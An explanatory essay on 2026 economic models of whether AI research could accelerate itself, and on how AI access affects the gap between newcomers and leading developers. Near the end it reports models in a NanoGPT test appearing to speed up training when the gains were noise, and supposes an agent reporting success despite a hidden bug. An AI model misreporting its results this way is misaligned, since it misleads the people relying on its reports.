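Two economic models from autumn 2026 examine whether AI research could keep speeding up without any more people or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, trace a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on capability) > 1

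Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, the return to research is below 1, and the other terms have to make up the shortfall.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from existing data that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. This is compatible with Anthropic's doubling, since Anthropic was also adding staff and chips. The estimate relies partly on what engineers say about their own productivity, so it has the same weakness as those surveys. The paper, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven others, calls the pair's earlier findings on substitution inconclusive.

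The paper also describes how progress could come in spurts. AI may quickly improve the parts of training where results are easy to check, then stall because the other parts limit further progress. Code that runs at 50% of a chip's peak speed can at most double in speed. An inexperienced buyer has more room for this kind of gain than a leading developer, so AI that is good only at optimization with easily checked results would help the buyer catch up in engineering. It would help less with choosing data or designing models.

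*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI, rejects the assumption that enough weak researchers can equal a strong one. The standard model of research implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which is implausible.

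Tadepalli instead divides research into complementary tasks, of which AI can do a share α and people have to do the rest. Progress can raise that share or let the same chips do more work on tasks that AI can already do. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if only the share rises, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

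Tadepalli estimates how many times each kind of progress doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if both values are above 1. The estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), and both values exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates of that rate differ about tenfold. The model also includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute they need for experiments, so it can't resolve the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

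### Equal and unequal access

Tadepalli's formula for research capacity can also be used to compare a buyer with a leading developer. Suppose, for illustration, that the buyer has 12 researchers, the developer has 1,200, and each side has enough chips to run the equivalent of 12,000 AI researchers on the tasks AI can do. The table gives capacity in researcher-equivalents, using the elasticity between tasks from Tadepalli's calibration, 0.61.

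| Share of research tasks AI can do | Buyer | Developer | Developer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1,200 | 100-fold |
| 50% | 70 | 5,100 | 74-fold |
| 90% | 2,500 | 13,200 | 5-fold |
| 99% | 11,500 | 13,200 | 1.15-fold |

When AI can do half the tasks, both organizations get far more done, but the developer keeps most of its lead because people still have to do the other half. Chips make up for missing staff only when AI can do nearly all the tasks. The table favors the buyer in one respect, because it counts a novice as equal to an experienced researcher.

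It also assumes that the buyer and the developer use the same AI. If the buyer rents a model that can do 50% of the tasks while the developer has a private one that can do 90%, the developer's lead is about 190-fold, which is wider than it was without any AI.

AI may narrow the expertise gap because anyone with money can rent a strong public model. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025, and they reported succeeding at technical tasks outside their usual expertise, according to Shibu (2025) in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. A buyer's ordinary software engineers could get similar help with dividing a model across chips or setting up automatic restarts, because methods for both are published. SpaceXAI has already used Grok 4.5 to rewrite training examples for its successor, work that would once have needed many more people.

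A country that rents an AI model becomes more capable, but its rivals can rent the same model. That matters little if the country wants a good model in its own language or a cluster that runs properly, but it matters a great deal if the country wants to reach the frontier, where success depends on doing better than others.

Leading developers also use their best models before anyone else can. By October 2026 Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models, called Models 2, 3 and 4 in METR's assessment, and METR included unreleased models in its estimate of the doubled pace. If a developer improves twice as fast as before, a four-month delay in getting each model leaves customers as far behind as an eight-month delay used to. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, guesses that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the public does.

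A buyer with idle GPUs can run only open-weight models on them, because the developers of the strongest closed models don't release the parameters. It would have to pay for access to the closed models, perhaps by renting out its chips as SpaceX did. Developers can also refuse access, as Anthropic did when it cut off xAI. Open-weight models are weaker, which matters much more because AI is also a tool for building the next model.

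Publication would reduce the leaders' advantage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing developers and shows that none can get ahead if all of them publish their findings at once. Real developers keep some research private, as the redactions in METR's assessment illustrate. Anthropic has learned something about organizing AI-assisted research that it won't share with competitors, so using AI researchers is itself becoming a skill that newcomers lack.

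On present evidence, AI probably narrows the gap between newcomers and leaders in routine engineering but widens it in frontier research. Newcomers have the most to gain from known methods, which public models can explain and apply. The leaders have private models, more chips to run them on, and experienced people for the tasks that AI can't yet do.

### Whether research judgement stays scarce

The most important of those remaining tasks is deciding which experiments are worth running. Anthropic's engineers were reluctant to delegate design and planning in 2025, but the share who used Claude for this work daily had risen from 1% to 10% in six months, according to the Japanese technology writer HPかわさき in *「仕事の6割でAI活用、生産性50％増」 Anthropicが自社エンジニアのAI利用実態を公開*. In November 2026, McCandlish said METR had found that AI still could not make the most important contributions to model training on its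 own. METR expected fully autonomous work to play a larger role soon.

Forecasters expect the next step soon. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Such extrapolations assume that judgement improves along with coding, even though coding is easier to train because its results are easier to check. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, though it changed its mind several times during the assessment.

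A buyer with spare chips might need less judgement if it lets agents test many ideas. About half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s, so a big cluster could be used to test thousands of ideas of that size. This is close to Sutton's recommendation to use search in place of insight. It works best when short experiments give reliable results, but many ideas that succeed in small tests fail in large runs.

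Someone also has to recognize a wrong answer. In the NanoGPT test, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to speed up training until METR checked carefully and found that the gains were random noise. Hugging Face's engineers found the bug in SmolLM3 only because they compared it with an older model, since its loss was falling smoothly. An agent told to lower the loss would have reported success, and novices would have had little reason to doubt it. Stronger models may learn to make such comparisons without prompting. Until they do so reliably, a buyer that relies on AI for expertise will still need a few people who can tell when the AI is mistaken. The engineers in Anthropic's survey worried that relying on Claude made this kind of skill harder to learn.
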